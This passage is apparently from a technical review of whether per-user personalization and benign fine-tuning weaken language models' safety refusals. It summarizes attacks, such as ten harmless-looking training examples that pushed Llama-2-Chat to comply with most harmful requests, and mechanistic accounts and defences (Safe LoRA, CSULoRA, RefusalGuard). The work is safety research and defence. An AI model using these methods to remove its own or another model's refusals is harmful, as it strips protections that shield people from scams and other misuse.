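| PROPER, Zhang and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, pretrained | LaMP, 6 tasks, OPPU's 100 users | Same as OPPU | None | Privacy, bias, transparency, accessibility, user autonomy |
| PEFT-U, Clarke and colleagues | Flan-T5, instruction-trained | 13 labelling tasks, over 15,000 users | Accuracy | None | No ethics section; limits of the data and of the methods compared |
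| LINEUP, Sui and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, pretrained | LaMP, 6 tasks, and a long-form version | Same as OPPU | Main results consist of task scores | Privacy, bias and manipulation, computing resources |
| Meta-LoRA, Wang and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct; also Qwen3-8B | HiCUPID, LaMP-QA | Win rate, CCS, personal gap | Main results consist of preference and quality scores | An appendix on limitations, privacy and safety |

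The papers on OPPU, Per-Pcs, PROPER and PEFT-U contain no refusal test, even in their appendices. Four papers are too few to represent the whole field, and others may well have run one. But later teams build on OPPU and compare their methods with it, so the choices in its paper have had an outsized influence on what those teams measure.

Some of these papers do mention harmful output. Tan and colleagues write in OPPU's ethics section that developers should monitor personal data and personalized models for bias to keep the models "fair and harmless in their responses". Tan, Liu and Jiang ask for "fair, unbiased, and safe responses" and warn that when users build adapters from one another's pieces, bias in one person's data could spread through the community. Sui and colleagues note that someone could manipulate the user data, and suggest that keeping the shared parts separate from the personal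 codes would make targeted audits easier.

In each case the danger comes from bad data. A developer who followed this advice would look through the histories for prejudice or tampering, find a few thousand ordinary film tags, and have no reason to look further. Screening would miss the damage that benign fine-tuning may do, because nothing is wrong with the data, and only a test of the model's answers would catch it.

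### The starting-model problem

Meta released Llama 2 as a pretrained model and as a chat model with safety training. The LaMP papers use the pretrained version. Tan, Liu and Jiang describe merging their task adapter into "pretrained weights", and Sui and colleagues call their unadapted baseline the pretrained model. OPPU uses an instruction-trained model, Vicuna, but only to write the users' profiles.

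Sui and colleagues' baseline scores show that this model is far from a chatbot. On movie tagging its accuracy is .032, below the roughly .067 expected from picking one of the 15 tags at random. Presumably it often continues the text with something that isn't a tag. After the shared round of training its accuracy is .470, close to OPPU's "non-personalized" figure of .478, which also describes a model after the shared round. LINEUP then raises accuracy to .645. By this measure the shared round changes the model's behaviour much more than the personal part does.

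A refusal test on the pretrained Llama-2-7B would be easy to misread. Suppose the model declined 4 of 100 harmful requests before personalization and 3 afterward. A paper could truthfully report that the adapter reduced refusals by one in a hundred. That would look reassuring, but researchers could infer almost nothing from it about a chat model that declined 95 of the same requests before personalization. It would not be evidence of danger either. At most, a researcher could learn the pretrained model's absolute rate of compliance with harmful requests, which matters to anyone who plans to release that particular model, and perhaps whether the adapted model has become so narrow that it answers everything with a film tag.

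PEFT-U's Flan-T5 is an intermediate case. Google trained it to follow instructions on a large collection of tasks, which makes it more useful than a purely pretrained model but is not the same as teaching it to refuse. Llama-3-8B-Instruct is the starting model in the table that most clearly has refusals it could lose, since Meta's post-training for the Llama 3 models includes safety training.

Three teams used Llama-2-7B, each for a sensible reason. Tan and colleagues chose it in 2024 as one of the most widely adopted open models. Zhang and colleagues kept it in 2025 for a fair comparison with prior work. Sui and colleagues kept it in 2026, when it was three years old, to match the code that most earlier teams had released. As a result, this line of research has stayed on a model with which researchers can't usefully answer the most obvious safety question.

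A team that matches earlier code can still test a second starting model. The chat version of Llama 2 has matrices of the same sizes as the pretrained version, so the same adapter code should work on it with little change. Its scores would not be comparable with those in the older papers, but the team could report them next to the usual ones. Sui and colleagues already report new scores for the earlier methods, averaged over three runs, and their figure for OPPU on movie tagging (.619) differs from the original (.600). Wang and colleagues have run OPPU on the Llama 3 instruct model. Those adapters, or new ones trained in the same way, would suit a refusal test much better than any of the LaMP adapters.

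In Augenstein and colleagues' on-device method, the starting model is the one that runs on the phone. If that model is safety-trained and also serves as a general assistant, the hypernetwork's adapters could change its refusals in ordinary use. Cao and colleagues' TAP-PER, like OPPU, would need a comparison with the model from before the shared round.

### Reasons for leaving the test out

The papers on OPPU, Per-Pcs, PROPER and PEFT-U give no reason for omitting refusal tests. The most likely reason is convention. LaMP has no such test, later teams report the metrics that earlier teams reported, and reviewers compare methods on the metrics they share. Convention doesn't justify the omission, since adding a refusal test would leave the existing metrics as comparable as before.

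A better defence is that the tasks are narrow, but this fits only some products, not what the researchers propose. It fully covers a product that uses the model only to suggest film tags and discards any output that isn't one of the 15 tags, because no user could ever see a scam email the model wrote. But Tan and colleagues present OPPU as a framework that can adapt to any text-generation task and to diverse instructions from users, and their introduction mentions chatbots, healthcare and education as areas where personalization matters. They also intend users to hold the weights, and a user who does can type anything into the model.

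Even LaMP's own free-text tasks could produce harmful text. In the tweet task, the sentence to reword could be a threat to a neighbour or a false accusation against a named person. A safety-trained model might decline to reword it, but might comply after its adapter is trained on thousands of immediate rewordings, under an instruction that forbids any explanation. Researchers could test this by adding such sentences to the task's test set.

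The LaMP papers can't support a conclusion that OPPU is safe to apply to a chat model. Their experiments start from a pretrained model that has no refusals to protect, so the experiments did not miss a collapse in safety that would have been easy to see. But the researchers offer their methods for general use, and the model that a company or a member of the public would want to personalize usually already follows instructions.

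Another argument is that the owner of a private adapter bears the risk. This argument has real force for an adult who trains an adapter at home and uses it alone, since that person can decide what to accept and could find a model without refusals elsewhere. It is weaker where other people could be hurt, such as the victims of a scam email. It also assumes that the owner knows about the risk, and an owner who has read only the film-tag scores does not. The owner also doesn't control everything that could weaken refusals. OPPU's users receive a shared model that someone else has already trained on the task, and a Per-Pcs user's adapter consists of pieces from strangers.

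Of the possible reasons for leaving out safety tests, the amount of work they need is the easiest to check. Tan and colleagues' tests contain 16,061 questions, and their main results compare 13 set-ups, which makes about 209,000 answers. The answers are short and total roughly 1.1 million tokens. Putting 100 harmful requests to each of the 100 users' adapters would take 10,000 answers, or two million tokens at 200 tokens each, about twice as much text as the main results required. Someone would also have to label the answers, and judge models can misread the one-word replies of a model trained on tags. But the adapters would already exist, and training a hundred of them took Tan and colleagues between 12 minutes and 12 hours, depending on the task. A team that found even this too much work could test the shared model before adding any private adapter, which would take 100 answers.

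## How harmless training data can weaken refusals

Researchers have known since 2023 that training on harmless data can make a chat model answer requests it used to refuse. They still disagree about the cause, and in some experiments the effect is small or absent.

### The first experiments

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat, the chat version of the model that the LaMP papers use, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could fine-tune only through OpenAI's service. Both models had been safety-trained. Some experiments imitated attackers. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples cost less than 20 cents and raised its harmful compliance rate from 1.8% to 88.8%.

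Other experiments imitated ordinary customers by using Alpaca, a public collection of about 52,000 everyday instructions with helpful answers. The team deleted 1,902 safety-related examples, to represent a customer who takes no precautions, and trained each model on the rest once. Before and after training, they gave each model the 520 harmful instructions in AdvBench, a public test set, and searched the replies for typical refusal phrases. Llama-2-7b-Chat's harmful compliance rate rose from 0 to 5.2%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 0.8% to 20.2%.

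Because a keyword search is a crude way to detect harmful replies, the team also wrote 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 grade the replies from 1 to 5. After benign training, the share of replies with the worst grade rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Both tests show damage to the Llama model, but one shows three times as much as the other. Benign training did the most consistent damage in four categories of request, including fraud, so a scam email is a fair example of the risk.

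Training only a small set of added weights gave no protection. LoRA on the Alpaca data raised Llama-2-7b-Chat's harmfulness rate on the 330 instructions from 0.3% to 25.2%, and a trained prefix, much like the one TAP-PER stores for each user, raised it to 24.8%. Full fine-tuning raised it only to 16.1%, but that run used a lower learning rate and larger batches, so the comparison doesn't show that adapters are worse. With a higher learning rate and small batches, full fine-tuning raised the rate to 46.4%. Longer training did not add to the damage, and after five passes over the data the rate was 13.0%. Qi and colleagues suspect that by then the model had overfitted and answered harmful requests less well.

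Researchers first suggested that the model may forget its safety training, or that being helpful may conflict with being harmless. Later researchers have proposed more specific causes.

### Refusals that depend on the first few tokens

A model generates each token based on the text so far, so the opening of a reply largely determines the rest. A reply that starts with "I can't help" will most likely continue as a refusal, while one that starts with "Sure, here is" will most likely go on to give an answer. Safety training can therefore succeed by changing little more than the opening. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) argues that fine-tuning would do less harm if it didn't change the model's probabilities for those early tokens, and proposes a training loss with that aim.

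One explanation for why benign fine-tuning weakens refusals is that every training example opens with an answer. Training only has to make answering slightly more likely than refusing at the first token or two. Once the model starts to answer a request for a scam email, it can write the rest from what it learned in pretraining.

For one attack, Qi and colleagues wrote ten examples with no harmful content. In each, the model either described itself as an obedient agent or carried out a harmless instruction after a fixed opening that began "Of course." Fine-tuning for five passes over these examples raised Llama-2-7b-Chat's harmfulness rate on the researchers' harmful test instructions from 0% to 72.1%.

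In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave one copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct extra safety training on 256 examples and another on 10,000, then trained both on 100 Alpaca examples. Afterwards, the first copy complied with 85.7% of harmful requests and the second with 59.6%. When the researchers made every reply begin with a phrase such as "I'm sorry", without changing any weights, the rates fell to 34.9% and 2.1%. Ten safety examples were enough to bring the rate back to zero. The models had evidently kept the ability to refuse.

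Guo and colleagues also copied the final layer's internal state from the undamaged model into the damaged one at the first token of the reply. This restored 96.9% of the preference for refusing, which they take as evidence that the damage lies in the last layers. But the final layer's state almost entirely determines the next token's scores, so copying it would restore the refusal wherever the damage was. The experiment with the fixed opening is better evidence.

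Some safety training methods affect the later tokens of a reply more than others. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how strongly training suppresses each token of an unsafe response. Between tokens 20 and 100, the average suppression was 3.3 with a standard method and 9.0 with one that trains the model in stages. A model trained in stages might keep more of its refusals after a per-user adapter is added.

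None of these researchers trained on a user's tags, titles or tweets, so applying their explanation to such data is inference. A film tag is one or two tokens long, so the whole training signal falls on the opening of the reply, whereas most of an Alpaca answer comes later. Tags and star ratings should therefore disturb the opening more, token for token, than titles or headlines of ten or eleven tokens. But they push the model towards "dystopia" or "4" rather than "Sure, here is", so a damaged model might answer a request for a scam email with a film tag, which is neither a refusal nor harmful compliance. Headlines and titles seem more dangerous because they train the model to start writing the requested text at once. Tweets learned by next-token prediction should have little effect on the opening of a reply, though they may cause some drift back towards plain text continuation.

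### A few sensitive directions in the weights

Another explanation concerns where in the weights refusals are stored. A model with seven billion weights can change in seven billion independent directions, and refusals may be sensitive to very few of them. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, identify these directions with the Fisher information matrix, F. To build it, they take the gradient of the log-probability of a safe response, which shows how much each weight affects that probability. They multiply the gradient by its own transpose and average the result over many responses. If fine-tuning changes the weights by a small amount Δθ, the loss of safe behaviour is roughly

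½ ΔθᵀFΔθ

Suppose a model had only two weights, and F had 100 and 0.01 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The penalty for changing the first weight by 0.1 would be 0.5, and the penalty for changing the second by the same amount would be 0.00005.

Measurements on real models show a similar imbalance. Guo and colleagues found that the sharpest direction in each block of weights accounted for 49% of the measured curvature for refusals, compared with 27% for science questions. Springer and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which removing a particular 3% of the weights destroyed a model's refusals, while removing a random 3% had little effect on them.

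The existence of a small set of sensitive directions doesn't fully explain why benign fine-tuning weakens refusals, because an update in a random direction would almost entirely miss them. If 1,000 out of seven billion directions were sensitive, they would receive about one part in seven million of the update's squared length. The explanation also needs a reason why harmless training moves the weights in those directions.

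The simplest explanation would be that some harmless examples happen to weaken refusals. Guo and colleagues tested this by ranking Alpaca examples by how closely their gradients resembled those of harmful examples. Full fine-tuning on 100 random examples gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a harmful compliance rate of 76.2%. The rate was still 52.7% with the 100 least similar examples, and 66.7% with a second ranking method. Selecting examples reduced the damage but did not prevent it, so filtering a user's history for suspicious items would probably not be enough.

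Springer and colleagues propose a subtler reason. The gradient g of the fine-tuning loss may avoid the sensitive directions at first, but it changes as the weights change. After a short training time t, which for plain gradient descent is the learning rate times the number of steps, the weights have moved by approximately

−t·g + (t²/2)·Hg

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The first term follows the initial gradient. The second describes how the path bends, and it can point into the sensitive directions even if the first does not. The movement in those directions then grows with t². Because the loss of safe behaviour depends on the square of the movement, it grows with t⁴, so doubling a short training run would multiply the damage by 16.

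The team proved this under stated conditions, including that the path bends towards the sensitive directions. They did not measure the bending, because second derivatives take too much computation for a model of this size. They instead tested an overlap score, calculated by putting the weight changes from a finished training run into the formula with F. The score mostly separated harmful datasets from benign ones after full fine-tuning but not after LoRA, which the team attributes to the different way LoRA changes a weight matrix. The best test of the theory therefore fails for the kind of training that per-user methods use.

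The idea of sensitive directions alone suggests, though this is again an inference, that the subject matter of a history is a poor guide to the risk, and that two people with equally innocent tags could get adapters with different effects. The bending path implies that the length of the history matters too. The average history for OPPU's product ratings is about 17 times as long as the one for film tags, so at the same batch size the adapter trained on it takes about 17 times as many steps. If both runs are short enough for the formula to hold, it should do far more than 17 times the damage. PROPER's higher learning rates would also increase t, as extra steps do.

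Guo and colleagues found that after benign fine-tuning, curvature for refusals rose 11-fold in one matrix of the model's last layer. That matrix belongs to the part of the layer that processes each position separately. OPPU's adapter corrects only attention matrices, so it might weaken refusals less, although its corrections still change the inputs to later matrices.

### When the effect appears

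In *CSULoRA*, Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026) needed adapters with weakened refusals to test a repair. They found the effect of benign data "inconsistent across datasets and hyperparameters", so they mixed 1,000 unsafe examples into 19,000 harmless ones instead. This is a remark about their set-up, not a measured rate, but it deserves some weight because finding the effect would have suited them.

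In *Accidental Vulnerability*, Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025) trained LoRA adapters for Llama-3.1-8B on Alpaca and on engineering, legal and cybersecurity data, then attacked the models with three kinds of automatically generated jailbreak. The average success rate was 18.8% before training and between 20.0% and 21.7% afterwards. The reported rates are consistent with a test of 80 prompts. If so, even the largest single rise, five percentage points, amounts to four more successful prompts. But the team stopped training as soon as the loss reached a fixed value, so the training may have been light. In the same set-up, training on openly harmful data raised the rate to 42.5% and 61.7%.

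The amount of data seems to matter most for adapters. In experiments by Guo and colleagues, full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples took Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 6.2% to 75.4%, but LoRA on the same examples left it at 2.4%. LoRA on 5,000 examples took it to 44.8%. Full fine-tuning on the 100 examples also damaged the model's general knowledge, lowering its score on the MMLU test from 69% to 55%. After LoRA on 5,000 examples, the MMLU score was still 65%, so a developer who checked only general ability would have noticed almost nothing. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct went from 7.3% to only 9.1% with LoRA on the 5,000 examples.

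*Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) compares six training objectives, all with LoRA and the same data, and finds a similar dependence on scale. After 25,000 to 50,000 tokens of training, the models were about equally vulnerable to jailbreaks. Between 200,000 and 400,000 tokens they diverged, and the rate of successful jailbreaks rose most steeply with the ordinary supervised objective, which OPPU also uses, and with direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. An objective that combines the two did best, with a rate of 8.7% after 800,000 tokens of maths problems. Its advantage may come partly from safety data, because the team used unsafe responses as the worse answers. The ordinary objective's disadvantage appears only in longer runs, and when averaged over all amounts of training, it was no worse than most of the others on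 maths, with a rate of 8.5%.

These thresholds are a rough guide to LaMP. Two or three passes over an average user's history make about 96,000 to 144,000 tokens, which falls between the two ranges. The shared round has more than a million tokens, well above both ranges, so refusals are more likely to disappear there. The thresholds may be different for short answers, since the loss covers only the answer's tokens.

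The form of the training answers matters too. In *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained LoRA adapters on four harmless datasets and put 5,000 harmful questions to the resulting models. Medical data raised Llama-3's share of unsafe answers from 4.4% to 15.3%. The share was only 4.5% when the training data was the same medical answers, rewritten by another model as structured lists without changing their meaning. A dataset about Singaporean culture did not make Llama-3 less safe, apparently because it had the same list format and because thousands of its answers included phrases such as "as an AI". Removing those phrases and putting the answers in the medical style raised the share to 39.3%, and adding instructions to play a role raised it to 64.2%. Mistral, which was less cautious to begin with, reacted differently to several of the datasets.

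LaMP's answers, such as tags, star ratings and headlines, are very different from structured lists, and users do not write "as an AI" in their reviews. The study did not test very short answers, but if the pattern holds for them, LaMP data would be among the kinds that weaken refusals more. Rewriting the answers would not work for a per-user adapter, because it has to learn the user's own wording.

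*The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning*, by Choudhari and Singh, reports the closest experiment to training on personal data. They trained small chat models of up to eight billion weights on 5,000 real pairs of messages between a booking service and its customers. On average, the share of harmful prompts in a public test that the models strongly refused fell from 42.6% to single digits. The damage was worst when the messages still contained names and other personal identifiers, which those models sometimes leaked in irrelevant answers. A person's emails and messages are full of such details. The experiment tested one shared model per company rather than one adapter per person, and the models strongly refused fewer than half the prompts even before training, but the training text is much more like a private history than Alpaca is.

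How much harmless training data weakens refusals also depends on the starting model. Springer and colleagues trained two small models with LoRA on three benign datasets and had a judge model grade the harmfulness of the models' replies to AdvBench from 1 to 5. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 1.11 before training and between 1.10 and 1.31 afterwards. Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct went from 1.24 to between 2.07 and 3.63. The team states that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but two of the Llama scores were slightly lower after training.

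The table lists safety results before and after LoRA fine-tuning on benign data. The studies used different tests and judges, so only the before and after scores within a row can be meaningfully compared. Researchers at the National Research Council Canada found that fine-tuning makes safety scores less consistent, so the smallest differences may be noise.

| Study | Starting model | Benign training data | Harmful compliance before | After |
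|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca, about 50,000 examples | 0.3% | 25.2% |
| Guo and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Alpaca, 100 examples | 6.2% | 2.4% |
| Guo and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Alpaca, 5,000 examples | 6.2% | 44.8% |
| Guo and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Alpaca, 5,000 examples | 7.3% | 9.1% |
| Li, Chen and colleagues | Llama-3 | Medical answers | 4.4% | 15.3% |
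| Li, Chen and colleagues | Llama-3 | The same answers as lists | 4.4% | 4.5% |
| Pandey and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Alpaca, early stopping | 18.8% (under jailbreaks) | 20.4% (under jailbreaks) |

### Defences as tests of the causes

If refusals depend on particular directions, a method that protects those directions should preserve refusals. Several teams have built methods to do this, and the methods' successes and failures are also evidence about why refusals weaken.

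Hsu, Tsai and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, correct an adapter after training by projection. For each adapted matrix they take the difference between the safety-trained model and its pretrained version:

V = W_aligned − W_base

V is the change that the developer's post-training made to the weights. In its simplest form, the projection replaces the adapter's correction BA with UUᵀBA, where the columns of U are the main output directions of V. This keeps only the part of the correction that lies along those directions. If V pointed only along the first of two axes, a column (3, 4) of the correction would become (3, 0). Safe LoRA applies the projection only in layers where it would change the correction by more than a set threshold.

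The projection preserves movement along V in either direction, so a correction equal to −V, which would exactly undo the safety training, would pass through unchanged. If the method works, it must be because the harmful part of a typical adapter lies outside the directions of V, or because removing everything outside those directions weakens the adapter as a whole. The method also needs the pretrained version of the model, which some developers do not release.

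Li, Si and colleagues (2025), in *SaLoRA*, protect a different set of directions. They first trained a simple classifier to recognize harmful exchanges from the internal activations of Llama-2-chat-7B. After LoRA training its accuracy fell by more than 10% at each layer, so the adapter had moved the activations that distinguish harmful requests. SaLoRA then feeds about 300 harmful prompts with safe responses through the model, finds the main output directions U of each layer on them, and multiplies the adapter's output by a fixed matrix

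C = I − UUᵀ

during training. Whatever the adapter learns, it can add nothing along U. Safe LoRA keeps only what lies inside its chosen directions, and SaLoRA removes everything that lies inside its own. The directions come from different sources, so the two methods do not contradict each other, but they cannot both rest on one simple picture of a safety region that training must avoid.

Marchenko Breneur and colleagues compared both methods with their own, CSULoRA. It uses the same V as Safe LoRA, but applies it to the input side of each matrix as well as the output side. It keeps the part of the correction that fits V on both sides and shrinks the other parts. The larger these are relative to the part it keeps, the more it shrinks them. The table shows harmful compliance on AdvBench after training on the mixture with 5% unsafe data.

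| | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Gemma-3-4B-it |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 2.7% | 2.5% |
| Ordinary LoRA | 60.6% | 48.9% |
| Safe LoRA | 62.1% | 4.0% |
| SaLoRA | 40.6% | 54.6% |
| CSULoRA | 1.7% | 1.4% |

Safe LoRA repaired Gemma almost completely and did nothing for Llama. Its threshold may be to blame, because at a lower setting it projected hardly any layers. CSULoRA worked on both models using directions computed from the original weights, which is some evidence that a small fixed set of directions matters. It also kept most of the training's benefit. On Llama, the score for following instructions was 73.6% before training, 83.0% with ordinary LoRA and 79.2% after the repair, so the method did more than cancel the adapter. Projecting onto the same number of random directions would show whether the choice of V matters. All of these runs included unsafe data, so they are only indirect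 evidence about training on film tags.

Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, work with activations instead of weights. They find a small set of directions in the original model's activations that lead to refusal, and they follow these during training. With only ten harmful examples, the activations for harmful requests moved away from these directions, the directions themselves rotated, and harmful compliance rose with the drift. Their method penalizes training for any change inside the refusal directions:

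‖P(h' − h)‖²

where h is the original activation, h' is the modified one and P projects onto the refusal directions. On three public tests, models trained this way had harmful compliance rates comparable to those of the original models. This supports the view that the drift is a cause of the damage and not only a symptom, though the drift measurements come from harmful training data.

RefusalGuard modifies activations with the same formula as PerFit's collective and personal shifts, so a developer could add its penalty to PerFit with little extra work. But RefusalGuard computes the penalty on the training inputs, which for a per-user adapter would be film descriptions or product reviews. A shift that barely changes activations along the refusal directions on a film description could still change them more on a request for a scam email. The developer would have to include some harmful requests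 when computing the penalty, even though the user's own data contain none.

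## Safety tests of individually trained reward models

The fine-tuning experiments of Qi and colleagues and their successors each produced one model for all users. In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a separate reward model for each user and measured safety before and after. A developer can use the scores from such a model to steer a language model towards one person's taste.

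### Training on one person's choices

To collect training data, a developer shows someone two responses to the same prompt x and records which one the person prefers. Call the preferred response y⁺ and the other one y⁻. The reward model r gives each a number, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns the two numbers into a probability that the person prefers y⁺:

P(y⁺ ≻ y⁻ | x) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

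where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If the model scores a short answer 2 and a long one 1, the formula predicts a 73% chance that the person prefers the short one. Training minimizes −log P, summed over all the pairs. The loss is 0.31 if the person did choose the short answer and 1.31 if the person chose the long one, so a wrong prediction changes the model more.

Developers usually pool many people's choices to train a single reward model. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization* gives the example of one user who prefers a formal response and another who prefers a casual one. The pooled model scores both responses about the same, which suits neither user. An individually trained reward model is trained with the same formula, but only on one user's choices.

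Dong and colleagues train each person's reward model with LoRA at rank 16, so it is a per-user adapter on a model that outputs a score instead of text. The learning rate is 0.0003, 30 times the rate in OPPU's private round. As with OPPU, the loss protects refusals only if the person's own pairs include them.

### Steering a language model with the scores

A personal reward model can guide a language model while it answers or during training. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) tried both with a small Qwen model in *Personalized RewardBench*. In best-of-N sampling, the language model wrote 16 responses to each prompt and the reward model picked the highest-scoring one. They also used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely.

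Best-of-N sampling can only choose among the responses that the language model writes, so if all 16 are refusals, the user gets a refusal. PPO can change what the model writes. If a developer used PPO to train an adapter for one person, the adapter would be like OPPU's, except that it would learn from scores instead of the person's own text.

### Eight methods and three datasets

Dong and colleagues compared eight ways of predicting a user's choices, apparently including the starting reward model without further training. The simplest alternatives to individual models are a pooled model, a pooled model with the user's ID in the prompt, and a language model whose prompt includes three similar past choices. Personalized Reward Modeling learns a vector for each user alongside a shared model. Variational Preference Learning infers such a vector from a few of the user's choices (Poddar, Wan and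 colleagues, 2024, *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*). Group Preference Optimization adds a small network that predicts choices from a few examples.

| Dataset | Users | Pairs | Pairs on which at least one user disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 6 simulated people with set preferences about expertise, amount of information and style | 53,000 | 100% |
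| TL;DR | 5 real people who compared summaries of Reddit posts | 179,000 | 49% |
| Personal-LLM | 8 existing reward models that stand in for people | 333,000 | 87% |

Individual models predicted choices well where users disagreed. With the most training data, they were right on 86% of Personal-LLM pairs and 80% of P-SOUPS pairs, compared with 74% and 49% for the pooled model. For one Personal-LLM user who agreed with the majority only 33% of the time, the individual model predicted 71% of choices correctly and the pooled model 35%. On TL;DR, where the annotators mostly agreed, individual models did slightly worse than the pooled model (62% compared with 64%). Personalized Reward Modeling beat the individual models by two to six percentage points on all three datasets.

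### RewardBench's safety category

Dong and colleagues ran their safety test on a reward model already trained for safety and reasoning, so further training could weaken those abilities, unlike in the LaMP experiments. They tested the model on RewardBench before and after further training. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced this benchmark, which consists of prompts with one better and one worse response each. A reward model gets a pair right if it scores the better response higher, and guessing would get 50%.

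In 490 of the safety category's 740 pairs, the better response refuses a dangerous, offensive or otherwise harmful request. The other 250 pairs use XSTest's harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, and the better response answers the question. A model that always scored refusals higher would get 66%, and one that always scored answers higher would get 34%. A model's score can therefore fall because it ranks more harmful answers above refusals, or because it ranks more needless refusals above good answers.

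### What happened to the safety scores

The table shows safety scores for the starting reward model and after three kinds of further training.

| Reward model | Personal-LLM | TL;DR | P-SOUPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| Individual models | 88% | 93% | 82% |
| Pooled model | 83% | 87% | 70% |
| Pooled model with user IDs | 83% | 93% | 70% |

Dong and colleagues call this kind of loss the "personalization tax", meaning that fitting a model to individual preferences can damage its general abilities. On P-SOUPS, the individual models' accuracy at predicting users' choices rose from 51% to 66%, while their safety score fell by ten points and their reasoning score by seven. On TL;DR, neither accuracy nor safety changed much. The paper describes the losses on P-SOUPS and Personal-LLM as substantial, but on Personal-LLM the individual models lost only four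 points on safety and one on reasoning.

The abstract reports safety misalignment of up to 20%, but the individual models' largest safety loss is ten points. The two pooled models lost 22 points on P-SOUPS, and one of them isn't personalized. The individual models also lost 20 points on P-SOUPS, but on ordinary chat questions rather than safety tests.

The pooled P-SOUPS model lost the most safety, and its accuracy fell from 51% to 49%. This doesn't match the word "tax", which suggests that models lose safety in exchange for a better fit. The losses seem to result from training on thousands of pairs that have little to do with safety, made worse when users' choices contradict one another. If so, separate training prevented some of the damage, and a developer who had to train on this data would do better with individual models than with a pooled one. Keeping the starting model unchanged would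 be safer than either.

A drop of ten points is about 74 of the 740 pairs. If all of them were pairs in which the refusal is better, the share of harmful answers that outscore refusals would rise by 15 points. If all of them were pairs with harmless questions, the whole loss would be over-refusal. The paper's table doesn't separate these cases. It gives one figure per dataset, presumably an average over five to eight users, so one user's model could be much worse than that figure.

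There is little evidence from real people. The simulated users in P-SOUPS and Personal-LLM never contradict themselves, unlike real people. TL;DR has real annotators, but individual training left accuracy at 65%, so it may have changed the model too little to reduce safety. Results for real users with strong and unusual preferences could fall anywhere between those for the simulated users and those for the TL;DR annotators. The individual models in the safety test were also less accurate than those in the main comparison (77% and 66% on the two synthetic datasets, against 86% and 80%), so a closer fit might have reduced safety more.

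### From a wrong ranking to a harmful reply

Suppose a personal reward model scores the harmful answer above the refusal in 30% of pairs. A system uses a language model to generate two replies to each request for a scam email, then sends the one that the reward model scores higher. When one reply is a refusal and the other is a usable scam email, the system will send the scam email about 30% of the time.

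A safety-trained language model would seldom write one harmful and one harmless reply to the same request, so the number of candidates matters too. If the model complies with a harmful request 5% of the time, there is a 56% chance that at least one of 16 independent replies is harmful. A reward model that ranks harmful answers first for 30% of requests would then make the system send a harmful reply 17% of the time, compared with 5% without a reward model. If it does so for only 8% of requests, the figure is 4.5%. Real replies to the same request tend to be similar, so 56% is probably too high, but drawing more candidates gives a faulty reward model more chances to pick a harmful one.

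There is no equally simple calculation for PPO. If the training prompts include harmful requests, the reward model's errors directly push the language model towards answering them. If the prompts are everyday questions, those errors never come up in training, and any effect on refusals depends on how far the weight changes carry over to other requests.

It is also uncertain how well a reward model's ranking scores predict the behaviour of a language model steered by it. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found that scores on its newer benchmark correlate strongly with best-of-N results and partly predict results after PPO, which also depend on whether the reward model and the language model come from the same model family. But *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among the top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench went with worse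 results after reinforcement learning. These studies mostly measure general quality, so they do not show how a lower safety score affects refusals.

A language model that refuses harmful requests doesn't necessarily rank responses well either. When Lambert and colleagues used Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a safety-trained chat model, to choose between responses, it got only 69% of the safety pairs right. A developer would have to test the steered language model's replies directly.

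### Later papers and the shared safety model

Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, introduced Meta Reward Modeling, which needs much less data per user. It builds each personal reward model from a few base functions φ that all users share:

r_u(x, y) = w₁·φ₁(x, y) + w₂·φ₂(x, y)

Only the two weights are specific to each user. Training chooses the base functions and starting weights so that a single adjustment on a handful of the user's choices gives a good fit. On PRISM, a dataset of real people's conversations with language models, the method predicted 65.3% of choices, compared with 64.4% for the best alternatives.

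The experiments measure only the accuracy of such predictions. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not extend the experiments to text generation and that the method does not explicitly enforce safety constraints. They suggest adding such constraints during the shared training, or combining the personal rewards with a shared safety model that filters or constrains unsafe outputs, but they implement neither.

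Testing this design for safety would take unusually little compute. A developer could run the two base functions once on RewardBench's 740 pairs, then apply each user's weights to the results to find the users whose models misrank pairs. For a harmful request, let d₁ and d₂ be the amounts by which the two base functions score the refusal above the harmful answer. A personal model with weights w₁ and w₂ ranks the pair correctly if w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ is positive. If d₁ = 2 and d₂ = −1, weights of 1 and 1 give a total of 1, so the refusal ranks higher. Weights of 0.4 and 1 give −0.2, so the harmful answer ranks higher.

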